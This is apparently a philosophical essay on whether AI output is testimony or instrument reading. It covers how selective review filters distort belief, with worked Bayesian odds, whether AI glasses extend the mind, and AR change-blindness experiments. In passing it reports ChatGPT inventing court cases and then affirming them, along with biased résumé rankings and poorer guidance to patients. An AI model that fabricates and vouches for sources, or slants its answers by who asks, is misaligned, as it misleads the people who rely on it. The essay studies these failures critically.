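Iizuka gives a reason for treating AI output as testimony. Someone who asks either a friend or ChatGPT who the 39th president of the United States was will get the same answer, Jimmy Carter, understand it in the same way and end up with the same belief. Christopher Green argues that a machine's output is testimony when the content, the user's state of mind, the abilities she uses and the experience of hearing the words all match those in a case of human testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends a notion of technological testimony that doesn't assume a human speaker.

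The opposing argument is that a machine can't take responsibility for what it produces. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) start from Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to act. They argue that if machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't be held to account for their claims either, and that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons in a conversation. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that a person who publicly asserts something should stand to lose reputation if it is false. Sanford Goldberg and Elizabeth Fricker also deny that machines are testifiers, and Fricker has described automated railway station announcements as fake testimony.

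This matters to the shopper because she can question someone who is responsible for a claim. A reviewer who writes that the lid came off has a name, or at least an account, and the shopper can ask which model he bought. If an AI summary includes the same claim and it is false, the AI loses nothing, and the company may deny making the claim.

According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), language models learn from the written traces of people telling each other things, but this doesn't make them participants in the conversation. The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than who said what, where a claim came from or what counted against it. A model might therefore reproduce a common complaint about kettle lids but lose the manufacturer's later correction.

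Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, are more skeptical. They argue that language models follow statistical patterns in text and don't form beliefs or track truth, so the same process produces true and false sentences. Even if they were right, people could still be justified in relying on an accurate summary, just as they are justified in relying on an accurate thermometer, which has no beliefs. Their other concern is a more serious problem for the instrument model. A search engine ranks documents and leaves the user to compare and judge the sources, whereas a generated answer merges the sources into one fluent text, which makes judging them optional.

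Several philosophers have looked for a category between instruments and testimony. Freiman thinks that the theory of instruments deals poorly with output in sentences, and that the theory of testimony requires a human speaker. He proposes a third category, "technology-based belief", for beliefs people acquire from machines that produce natural language. This category describes the situation accurately, but Iizuka objects that Freiman does not explain when such a belief would be justified.

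Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, has a similar complaint about "AI-testimony", Freiman's later term for output that reads like human testimony and that no human directly helped produce. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union with AI and hands in the best one. The professor sees through the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media. The case seems to be exactly the kind that Freiman's definition should cover, but it may fall outside the definition because the student chose the essay. Bell recommends keeping the old concepts unchanged and reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, unless some difference matters to the question at hand. For example, a layperson choosing between two AI systems could compare their track records, their possible biases and whether other authorities agree with them,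 as she would with two rival experts.

In a 2026 conference abstract from UC Irvine, Ted Mark treats AI output as an indirect report of what some authority would say if asked. One of his conditions for believing the output is that the imagined speaker really is an authority on the subject.

According to Iizuka, whether an AI system's output serves as testimony or as an instrument's output depends on how the user treats it, not on the machine. Users treat it as testimony when they take it at face value and as an instrument's output when they interpret it, for example by reading "buyers like it" as a sign that few reviews were angry. Iizuka also uses a small model to show how a user's judgment can make up for an unreliable source. Suppose 60% of an AI system's statements are true, and the user correctly recognizes a statement as true or false 90% of the time. The user rightly believes 0.6 ×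 0.9 = 54% of all the statements and wrongly believes 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of them, so 54 out of every 58 believed statements are true, or about 93%. If the user's judgment were no better than a coin toss, the figure would be 60%, the same as the system's accuracy. Iizuka doesn't claim that real users judge this well. He points out that nobody knows whether false AI statements carry signs that people can detect, and that people who unconsciously treat a program as a person may look for the wrong ones.

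Both models probably apply to a summary of reviews, each to a different part. The shopper trusts the reviewers to have told the truth about their kettles, which is ordinary testimony. She also trusts the system to have picked and condensed their words properly. The instrument model fits here, because she needs to know how often the system gets this right. If it condenses badly, the summary can mislead her even when the reviewers are honest.

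### When the device edits the check

People often check testimony against their senses. If a friend says she has a puppy, you can go and see it. Reductionists build such checks into their theory, which holds that the reasons for trusting a speaker must ultimately come from something other than testimony. Non-reductionists rely on the senses too, because many defeaters, or reasons to doubt what one has been told, come from what people see. For example, an empty platform can make a traveler doubt the departure board.

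A spoken summary leaves this check in place. If the voice in the shopper's ear says a kettle holds two liters, she can read the marking on its side. But suppose she is wearing a pass-through headset, and the system that generates the voice can also redraw the marking. If the voice and the displayed marking are each right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, agreement between them raises even odds that the kettle holds two liters to 81 to 1. If the display just copies the voice, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as before she looked, though she thinks she has confirmed the claim.

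The headset's track record has the same problem. On Sosa's account, a person can become justified in trusting an instrument by seeing that it is accurate. But if the headset edits the scenes its wearer uses to test it, it will seem accurate every time. She will have what looks to her like good reason to trust an unreliable headset.

Sosa thinks that people may trust their senses by default but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. An altered view is an instrument's output that the wearer experiences as sight. Rosenberg distinguishes annotating a view from altering what the user takes to be real. A wearer who notices a floating label can treat it as a readout and wonder where it came from. But if the headset replaces a poster with bare wall, she trusts what she sees as she would trust her own eyes. The altered view is a poor fit for the model of testimony, because nobody has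 told her that the wall is bare. It should be held to the standard for instruments, which requires some rational basis for trust. She is unlikely to apply that standard, though, because she doesn't know that the bare wall is the headset's output.

If justification depends only on the reasons available to a person, a wearer who doesn't know that the headset removes things may be justified in her false belief about the wall. Sosa would deny that it is justified, because the headset is unreliable about posters. On either view, she is missing information she would want.

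*Self++* (2026), a design proposal for extended reality (augmented, mixed and virtual reality), says that a system must disclose how it filters what users perceive, so that they don't mistake "a curated evidential stream for objective reality". It would also let users set and revise the limits. A wearer who read a general notice about filtering still wouldn't know what was missing from a particular wall.

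Spectacles also change what reaches the eye, and no one expects a short-sighted person to investigate them before trusting them. Lehrer, who invented the Truetemp thought experiment, distinguished instruments that aid the senses, such as reading glasses, from instruments such as microscopes that provide information people couldn't otherwise get. To learn from a microscope, a person has to accept the instrument and the theory behind it as trustworthy, whereas with reading glasses she only has to trust her own senses. A headset needs the stricter treatment even when it shows an ordinary shop that the wearer could see without it, because it could blur recall notices and leave price tags sharp. A lens bends light by the same rule wherever the light comes from, and its distortions are the same every day, so the wearer soon learns to allow for them.

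A simple hearing aid amplifies the pitches that its wearer hears poorly. Many newer ones also favor speech from in front and suppress sounds that they classify as noise, so a wearer may miss a bicycle bell behind him. But he can learn how the aid filters sound, and turn his head or change the setting. A photograph leaves out everything beyond the frame, and someone may have retouched it. But the viewer knows that she is looking at a picture, and her trust in it usually depends partly on the camera and partly on whoever took or published it.

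When AI edits what people see, the edits can depend on what an object is, who is looking and what the operator currently wants. A good record with one kind of object is then weak evidence about another. If a headset has shown walls and doorways accurately for months, its wearer still has little reason to think it would show her a recall notice. Some such devices can still be trustworthy. A headset that outlines curbs for someone with poor sight also responds to what things are, but testers can measure how often it misses a curb, as long as they test it on curbs and not just on other objects.

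### Four genuine reviews out of ten

A filter can mislead people without altering anything. Suppose the shopper wants to know whether a kettle is durable and initially thinks the probability that it is durable is 0.5. Ten buyers have reviewed it independently. Each review has a 2/3 chance of being favorable if the kettle is durable and a 1/3 chance if it isn't. Five of the ten are favorable, and her glasses show her four of those, word for word.

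Bayes' rule gives the confidence she should have after seeing some evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

A favorable review is twice as likely if the kettle is durable, so each one doubles the odds that it is durable, and each unfavorable review halves them. Someone who starts with even odds and reads all ten reviews, five favorable and five unfavorable, ends with even odds. Someone who starts with even odds but takes the four favorable reviews on display for all the evidence ends with odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

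Now suppose the shopper knows that the glasses show four favorable reviews whenever there are at least four. When she sees four, she learns only that at least four of the ten reviews are favorable. Suppose each review is independently favorable with probability 2/3 if the kettle is durable and 1/3 if it isn't. The chance of at least four favorable reviews is then about 0.98 for a durable kettle and 0.44 for one that isn't. If she started at even odds, the odds that the kettle is durable are now 0.98 to 0.44, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.69.

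| What the shopper goes by | Odds that the kettle is durable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four favorable reviews, taken as all the evidence | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Four favorable reviews, and the rule that selected them | about 2.2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| All ten reviews | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

The same four reviews would justify a probability of 0.94 for the claim if the glasses had drawn four at random and all happened to be favorable. With these ten reviews, that would happen once in 42 draws on average. So how much the reviews support the claim depends on how the glasses chose them, and she can't find that out by reading the reviews more carefully.

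If the kettle isn't durable, the glasses will still find four favorable reviews 44% of the time. That chance rises to more than 99% when there are thirty reviews to choose from. A shopper who takes the four reviews at face value ends up 94% confident that the kettle is durable when it isn't. With thirty reviews, the display carries almost no information about durability, but it looks the same and would persuade her just as much.

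A filter is therefore not trustworthy just because each item it shows is accurate. An auditor who checked each displayed review against the original would find no errors. All four reviewers may also be honest and reliable, which would justify the shopper's trust in them, but none of them chose which reviews she would see. Knowing the selection rule protects her from overconfidence, but she still can't see the missing reviews. Her 0.69 is right given what she knows, but the full set of reviews supports 0.50.

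The numbers depend on simplifying assumptions. Real reviewers influence one another, and shoppers rarely know how likely a good kettle is to get a good review. The calculation also shows only what a person should conclude. Experiments are needed to measure how much accurate but slanted summaries actually change people's opinions.

### A 2026 proposal for warranted reliance

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) propose conditions for relying on generative AI in high-stakes professional work. They ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, verify it, contest it or hold back. They assume the system is accurate enough and add three conditions, derived from the idea that a trustworthy speaker is both competent and responsive to the needs of the people who depend on her.

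Their condition of epistemic humility requires a system to signal its limits throughout a conversation, in a way that users can act on. They illustrate it with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. Hedging the first answer better would not have been enough if ChatGPT had dropped the hedge when the lawyer asked for reassurance.

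Epistemic access means the user can find out what evidence supports a claim and why the system selected it, and can challenge the result. Citations alone don't provide this. Karnatak and colleagues cite tests in which three legal research tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Some answers cited real cases that didn't support the point. To catch that kind of error, a lawyer has to read the case and work out what the court decided.

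The remaining condition is resistance to epistemic injustice, which happens when people's knowledge or experience counts for less because of who they are. One example is an audit of three models that matched 554 résumés to 571 job descriptions. Changing only the name on a résumé changed the rankings, and the models favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons.

The kettle filter fails the access condition because the shopper couldn't find out why she was seeing those four reviews or what the other six said. All four would pass a test of accuracy, so the access condition improves on checking outputs one at a time, which would miss this problem.

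The case for making all three conditions necessary is weaker. Karnatak and colleagues argue that doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another, citing systems that meet two and still have a serious defect. But a defect can weaken someone's grounds for belief without removing them. The stranger who directs a traveler to her hotel doesn't cite sources or say how reliable he is, yet most philosophers would say she is justified in believing him. A stricter standard makes sense for a court filing, where mistakes can have serious consequences and there is time to check, but it is less convincing for an everyday item like a kettle.

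Injustice also may not always affect the user's own grounds for trust. The name-sensitive rankings do give a recruiter bad evidence about who is qualified. Another of their examples is IatroBench, a benchmark in which five AI models gave more complete guidance when a medical question seemed to come from a physician than when a patient asked about the same case. The patient has good reason to complain, but a physician who receives accurate, well-sourced guidance seems justified in relying on it, however badly the system treats patients. In that case the condition seems to concern fairness more than whether trust is justified.

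Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, put more of the burden on the system. They want AI systems to demonstrate competence, behave honestly and with intellectual humility, and make falsifiable claims. A system should be able to set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would overturn its conclusion. They warn that models' current explanations can be plausible after-the-fact rationalizations. That is also a problem for epistemic access, because a user who inspects a false explanation may become more confident. Karnatak and colleagues describe a related failure, misinformed deference, in which people attend carefully to misleading signs of reliability.

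Another gap, which Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge, is that they offer no scoring method, and that what counts as enough humility or access will vary from setting to setting. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) describe a test that people can run in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. They ask a model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it without changing the decision, add details that make it more specific, and move it to a broader or related situation. A recommendation that changes under repetition or rewording gets no warrant. One that stays the same gets conditional, basic or strong warrant, depending on whether it also stays the same when the details and the situation change. In a set of 100 questions, people who judged the choices independently tended to agree more with one another where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. This held for all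 seven models and was statistically significant for six.

However, a stable recommendation can still be wrong. A model that always recommended the sponsor's kettle would pass every one of these tests. The method can detect a recommendation that depends on incidental wording, but not a consistent slant like the filter's in the kettle example.

None of these proposals deals well with edited perception. Humility and access both depend on the user noticing an output and being able to question it. A shopper can ask the voice in her ear which reviews it drew on. But if her headset has replaced a poster with bare wall, the headset would have to mark the edit before she could ask about it.

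## Whether a device can become part of its user's mind

A shopper who remembers that her old kettle held two liters believes it without asking for a source, and nobody would say she has deferred to anything. The standards for testimony and for instruments apply to sources outside the person who relies on them. If AI glasses could become part of their wearer's mind, as her memory is, then relying on them might be no more a loss of epistemic autonomy than remembering is.

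### Otto's notebook

The extended mind is the thesis that a tool used in the right way is part of its user's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in her head in about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that the implant's work would clearly count as thinking, and that the button does the same work outside the skull.

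Under what philosophers call the parity principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does something that we would unhesitatingly call cognitive had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had his belief before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Saying instead that he only believed the notebook held the address would add a step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody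 explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory.

They also imagine a twin who matches Otto exactly from the skin inward, but who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. The two men have different beliefs, and the difference lies in their notebooks.

Four conditions make Otto's case a clear one:

- *Availability.* He always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
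- *Easy access.* He can get the information without difficulty.
- *Automatic endorsement.* He believes what he reads there as soon as he reads it.
- *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also don't require the information to be always available. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, just as Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep.

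### Glasses and summary assistants

| Condition | AI glasses | Summary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Most of a day for listening, about an hour for continuous AR on Snap's SPECS | Wherever the user has a connection |
| Easy access | A spoken question or a glance | A typed or spoken question |
| Automatic endorsement | Varies for spoken answers; an edited view gets it unless the wearer notices the edit | Varies with the user and the question |
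| Past endorsement | Only for what the wearer saved | Only for the user's own notes and documents |

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions for being part of a user's mind, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. AI glasses make access much easier. Having to read information from a display doesn't rule the glasses out. Clark and Chalmers mention the Terminator, the film robot whose memories appear as text in its field of view, and see no reason to deny that they are memories.

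Past endorsement is the condition that causes trouble. Suppose the shopper measures the shelf where her kettle has to fit, tells the glasses it is 30 centimeters deep, and sees the figure a week later in the shop. That is very close to Otto's case. But she had never accepted the sentence "Buyers like it", which didn't exist until she asked for it. If past endorsement isn't necessary, it is hard to explain why she didn't already believe everything the assistant would have told her. So the glasses could be part of her mind when they return her own measurement, but an outside source when they summarize strangers' reviews.

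It is easier to argue that the assistant is part of her thinking than that it holds her beliefs. A shopper who reads forty reviews and forms an overall impression is thinking, so by the parity principle a program that condenses them for her does some of her thinking. But if she read them herself, she would also notice the six people whose lids came off over boiling water. Whether the program does the same thing she would have done depends on how loosely one describes the task, and the parity principle doesn't specify how detailed the description should be. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses drawing and writing to argue that generative AI needs a category separate from extension. That seems right, at least for content, because a generative system supplies things its user never thought of, while a notebook returns what its owner put in.

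Clark is more willing to count AI as part of the user's mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that "fluidly incorporate non-biological resources", and that people should judge AI's threats and promises with this in mind. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, Clark says that outside information counts as part of the extended mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. He expects personalized AI to make this routine. He doesn't think every such combination is good, and he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", in which people get better at estimating what to trust and when. He also told New Scientist that relying on online services leaves people vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

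### If the device is part of the thinker

The argument that extension protects autonomy starts from the premise that people don't give up autonomy by relying on their own memory. The second premise is that a well-integrated device does the same job as memory, and that it makes no difference whether the job is done inside or outside the skull. It follows that people don't give up autonomy by relying on the device either. The argument is most persuasive for people like Otto, who would be less able to run his own life if someone took away his notebook to make him more self-reliant.

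Treating a device as part of its user's mind also makes tampering with it look worse. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos pursue the idea in a paper, listed by the Extended Knowledge Project, on whether having your computer compromised is a personal assault. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. It argues that if a system is part of how someone thinks, a company that cuts off a long conversation or withdraws a model is intervening in that person's cognition and must justify doing so. It cites OpenAI's 2026 retirement of GPT-4o, which affected an estimated 800,000 users.

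Gordon (2024), in *Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality*, defends AR against two objections that bioethicists have raised to drugs that boost healthy people's thinking. One is that the drugs make success too easy to be much of an achievement. Gordon imagines a heart surgeon who examines the tissue, monitors vital signs, consults the medical records and concludes that the patient needs watching for a complication. Another surgeon reaches the same conclusion while looking only at the heart, because an AR display puts the other information in view. Gordon argues that the second surgeon's skill still explains the success, since an amateur wearing the same display couldn't have reached that conclusion. Similarly, a mathematician still gets the credit for a proof even if she needed a good breakfast to finish it.

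The layout of objects helps people think even without AR. In Karl Duncker's candle test, people more easily see that a box can hold a candle when the box is empty than when it is full of tacks, and we still credit them with the solution. AR can also lead people to think more. A designer who can try fifty pieces of furniture in a virtual room may compare many arrangements, while one who works from imagination may settle for the first that fits.

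The other objection is that enhanced thinking is inauthentic. If authenticity means acting on values one endorses on reflection, a surgeon who values good tools acts authentically when she uses them. To those who think authenticity means expressing an essential self, Gordon replies that using tools is at least compatible with whatever is essential to people. Gordon contrasts AR with an imagined brain-computer interface that does all the thinking, feeding medical information to its user and making medical skill unnecessary.

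This contrast applies in the kettle shop, where glasses that show each kettle's capacity and wattage leave the comparison to the shopper, while a voice that names the one to buy makes the comparison for them. But people can deserve credit for an inference without having control over their beliefs. If the hospital's display left out an abnormal reading, the surgeon could reason well from the remaining readings and still reach a conclusion determined by the omission.

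### Connection, ownership and updates

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a causal connection to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. A kettle's whistle reliably brings its owner to the kitchen, but no one thinks the whistle is part of her mind. Critics in this tradition also say that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people use them as language, while thoughts have meaning of their own.

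Clark and Chalmers can reply that they argue from what the notebook does, not merely from its connection to Otto. But a critic who is sure that notebooks aren't parts of minds can apply the parity principle in reverse and say that a process in the head that worked just like a notebook wouldn't be part of the mind either. The examples alone don't show which way to reason, and the dispute has lasted more than twenty years. Bye and Kuhlmann think their demand on companies holds either way, because disrupting a support that someone actively reasons with needs justification even if the support is outside the mind. If Adams and Aizawa are right, though, the argument that extension protects autonomy fails, and the glasses are a source that the shopper should assess like any other.

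Even philosophers who accept that a device can become part of its user's mind worry about whom the device serves. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, point out that most writing on cognitive scaffolding concerns supports that help their users. Hostile scaffolding depends on the same human ability to think with outside structures, but it undermines or exploits the user and serves someone else's interests. Electronic gambling machines are a leading example. Spurrett, in *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies*, adds the cigarette, which its makers refined in ways that made taking nicotine more harmful.

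AR can be used against its users. Ariso (2017), introducing the collection *Augmented Reality*, notes that a system can hide options to favor interests that its user may not share, and that the user may take the displayed options to be the only ones. The shopper with three labeled kettles out of forty is in this position. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* makes the broader point that phone users extend their minds into things that companies own, monitor and in some ways manipulate. Otto's notebook may contain errors, but nobody else earns money from what he reads in it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes that people can also become parts of a machine's extended thinking, which is a fair description of a feed that learns from its users' reactions.

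Companies also update their products remotely. Clark and Chalmers consider tampering and reply that the possibility of a surgeon tampering with Inga's brain doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. Tampering with a notebook is also unlikely, but changes to a commercial AI service are routine, and the user may not hear about them.

Suppose a faulty update changes the shopper's saved shelf depth from 30 centimeters to 20. By the reasoning in the case of Otto's twin, she goes to bed believing that the shelf is 30 centimeters deep and wakes up believing that it is 20, without having learned or considered anything. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had altered, but don't answer the question. If belief requires past endorsement, she doesn't believe the new figure until she accepts it. Otherwise, a company can change what people believe by changing a file. Defenders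 of the extended mind who care about autonomy therefore have good reason to keep the endorsement condition, but it excludes most of what AI systems tell people.

### Trusting automatically and still noticing errors

Automatic endorsement causes a deeper problem. A device qualifies as part of someone's mind only if she believes its output without checking it, but checking is how she would catch its mistakes. The more the shopper trusts her glasses, the better they qualify as part of her mind, and the less likely she is to question a false label.

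Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, tries to resolve this by adding a condition from Duncan Pritchard. Besides having access to the device and trusting it by default, the user must take "cognitive ownership" of it, which means recognizing, on good grounds, that it is reliable. Carter imagines scientists who secretly fit a blind person with a system that turns camera images into touch. Like Truetemp with his hidden thermometer, this person may form true beliefs but has no idea why those beliefs are reliable.

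Two of Carter's cases are close to AI glasses. One is Michael Lynch's story of "neuromedia", phones connected directly to the brain. After several generations have depended on them, a disaster destroys the network and leaves people helpless. Carter sees a mild version of this helplessness in drivers who rely on satellite navigation. In simulations, these drivers are more likely than those used to paper maps to pass the same place twice without noticing. Even before the disaster, neuromedia users can't establish that their devices are reliable by consulting them, just as nobody can show that a law is valid by citing a sentence in it that says it is valid.

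In the other case, a visitor to a new town picks an activity from five search results, then follows a suggested query to learn more. She thinks her own preferences led her to her conclusions, but designers chose the options she saw at each step. She claims more ownership of her inquiry than she has, while the neuromedia users would probably admit their dependence.

Carter thinks that neuromedia users and the visitor can both regain their autonomy without giving up the technology. Neuromedia users could keep using other sources of information and calibrate the devices against them. The visitor could learn how menus steer people and correct for it, and Carter cites a study in which such training reduced framing effects in medical decisions. An attentive user also builds up a track record. Carter concludes that a device integrated in this way can be part of what makes a person autonomous.

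This reply removes much of the tension, because trusting automatically and monitoring for error can happen at different times. People believe their memories without checking them, but reconsider when a memory clashes with a photograph. The shopper could accept what the voice says about kettles and still question it when it calls a cracked one intact. She bought the glasses to avoid reading reviews and inspecting kettles, but she has to do some of both to stay able to notice such errors.

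Monitoring works less well for an edited view, because a pass-through headset could alter the photograph as well as the scene. Carter also sets a fairly low bar for ownership. He says it may be enough to appreciate that a resource is reliable and to have a rough idea of what it does reliably. The shopper could meet that standard after months of accurate price tags and still have no grounds for trusting the headset about recall notices.

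### Augmented skepticism

Palermos (2017), in *Augmented Skepticism*, sees a danger in integration itself. AR systems rely on potentially deceptive additions to what users see. If users have integrated the system so fully that they treat its output like ordinary sight, these additions could make them much worse at knowing what is around them. They might eventually be unable to tell virtual objects from real ones, a condition Palermos calls augmented skepticism.

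In a 2022 paper on AR that Gordon draws on, Turner explains that this claim is more moderate than the traditional doubt about whether anyone can know that a physical world exists. Ordinarily, a person can know that there is a chair in front of her by seeing it in good light, with no reason for doubt. Someone surrounded by lifelike virtual chairs does have a reason for doubt, and may need to touch the chair or walk around it first, even when it is real. Convincing fakes thus cause false beliefs and also act as defeaters for true ones. They can also cause injuries, if someone sits on a virtual couch or walks into a real wall she thinks is virtual.

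Palermos suggests training users to recognize virtual objects and designing the objects to be recognizable, for example with fluorescent borders or a see-through look. Laws requiring such designs would spare users from constantly checking whether objects are real. These measures should work well for added objects. Users can immediately recognize a virtual vase by its glowing outline, and their hands pass through it. The measures would help less with removed objects, which leave nothing to outline. A designer would have to mark the gap, which would partly defeat the purpose of hiding the object.

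Turner considers future glasses or contact lenses that would replace the smartphone and place web content throughout the user's surroundings. Paul Smart, who named this idea the Real-World Web, hopes such a device would be coupled closely enough with its user's thinking to meet the conditions for an extended mind. Turner accepts that it could help people, for instance by labeling familiar faces for someone with Alzheimer's disease, but expects it to worsen several of the Web's existing problems.

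One risk is distraction. Companies that live on advertising already compete for attention on phone screens, and AR would let them compete inside the visual field, in what Turner calls the augmented attention economy. The device's sensors would also record where the wearer looks and perhaps how she feels, which would help companies hold her attention. Turner also draws on the psychologist J. J. Gibson's idea of an affordance, an opportunity for action that someone perceives in an object. A chair invites sitting, and Turner argues that a virtual object invites the mental act of attending to it. If people govern their inquiries partly by choosing what to look at, a view full of such objects would weaken that control even if every label were true. Turner therefore defends users' right to block virtual advertisements.

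The argument from affordances is weaker than the argument from business incentives. Turner acknowledges that real objects invite attention too, and that people get used to busy streets. Virtual objects would be worse because companies could add as many as they liked and tailor them to each wearer. Turner grants that all this is speculative. It also assumes that AR companies would make money the same way today's platforms do.

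Turner's other main worry, the "problem of other augmented minds," is that wearers won't know what other people see. One visitor to a city might think it is dirty and dangerous and wear a device that brings litter into sharp focus and reports recent crimes nearby. Another might think the city is clean and safe and wear a device that hides the litter. Both would find their beliefs confirmed. Rival platforms would divide people further. David Chalmers imagines one that puts a virtual piano in Washington Square, another that puts a sign there and a third that leaves the spot empty. Experimenters have staged versions of Turner's problem with headsets.

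Users can often discover an edit only through other people, so this problem bears on autonomy. The customer who might have told the shopper about the poster will say nothing if his headset hides it too, and his silence will seem to confirm what she sees. If he does mention it, she may assume that he is looking at a virtual advertisement meant for him, and so dismiss a real defeater.

### Autonomy inside the mind

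Even if the glasses are part of the shopper's mind, it doesn't follow that she governs the beliefs they give her. Beth, the brainwashed twin in Carter's example, held her belief entirely in her own head, yet Carter denied that it was autonomous. The argument that extension protects autonomy depends on the assumption that relying on one's own memory never means giving up autonomy. That is plausible only when nobody has interfered with the memory for purposes of their own.

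The parity principle supports this answer. If a process in the shopper's brain removed recall notices from her view because a manufacturer had paid for it, nobody would call her self-governing just because the process was hers. The same judgment applies when the process runs in a headset. The extended mind thesis therefore doesn't settle whether she is autonomous, even if it makes the headset part of her mind. She still needs to know about the influence and be able to check and revise what it leads her to believe.

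The move does affect what the remedy should be. Advising people to depend less on their devices makes sense if the devices are outside sources, but for Otto it would mean using his memory less. He would benefit more from a notebook that nobody else can rewrite and another way to find the museum when the notebook is wrong. If the thesis is true, a company that secretly edits what a wearer sees is altering part of her, which is a more serious wrong than giving her bad information.

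## Headset experiments that add, alter or replace what people see

The shopper's headset can mislead her about the poster only if she doesn't notice the edit. Her failure to notice is an assumption of the example, and real people might notice. Since 2023 several research groups have put participants in pass-through headsets, changed part of what they saw and recorded how they reacted.

The researchers scripted all of these changes in advance. No AI system chose what to add or hide, so the results measure how susceptible people are, not how often products mislead them. Testing such changes on the public would be hard to justify. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality*, tested manipulative AR designs in a virtual copy of a street, partly because testing them on a real street would have put people at risk and broken their university's ethics rules.

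### Why people miss large changes

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in what one is looking at. A sudden change normally produces a flicker that draws the eye, but viewers miss the flicker if the change happens during a blink, a quick eye movement or a cut in a film. They can then find the change only by comparing the scene with their memory of it, which holds few details. In an experiment by psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, an experimenter started a conversation with a stranger, and then a different person took the experimenter's place. Some of the strangers kept talking without hesitation.

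Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard. Under the paper's definition, the object must be unexpected, because people who know that something may appear keep some attention free for it. If they still miss it, the cause is divided attention.

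Change blindness could explain why the shopper misses the poster vanishing while she blinks, and inattentional blindness could explain why she misses something odd that the headset adds to the shelf while she compares prices. But if the headset hid the poster before she turned into the aisle, she could be fooled without either, because she would see no change and nothing odd.

Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles in which standard measures of cognitive ability, including working memory and fluid intelligence, hardly predicted who would notice the unexpected object. This poses a difficulty for accounts of autonomy as a virtue. Matheson's autonomous person judges well when to look into something for herself, but she can't exercise that judgment about an edit she doesn't notice.

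However, people who say they noticed nothing may still have seen something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, a red line flashed at one side of the screen while participants judged the lengths of a cross's arms. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of that group then named the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the simplest reading, about 27% of the group had some idea of the side and the rest guessed. Participants in a later experiment also tended to say "no" when unsure. So a finding that nobody noticed a change in a headset experiment shows only that nobody reported noticing it.

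Wearing a headset and being busy in it may make edits harder to notice. Keyvanara and Allison (2026), in *Inattentional Blindness in Virtual Reality Multisensory Tasks*, found that people were generally less sensitive to small shifts of a virtual scene while they were moving an object in it. Even unaltered camera video affects how people look around. In a block-building experiment, *Passthrough Rigidity* (2026) found that people wearing a pass-through headset moved their heads less, kept their gaze nearer the center, blinked more and moved their hands more slowly, and it attributes these changes to the headset's narrower view. People who look around less presumably have fewer chances to notice an edit at the edge of their view.

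### Live video replaced by a copy of the room

In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) replaced the entire view of 20 participants wearing pass-through headsets, switching from live camera video to a three-dimensional computer reconstruction of the same surroundings. They wanted to use a common virtual reality technique, which turns the scene slightly more or less than the wearer's head turns so that people can explore a large virtual space inside a small real room. This is difficult with live video, but the reconstruction makes it possible.

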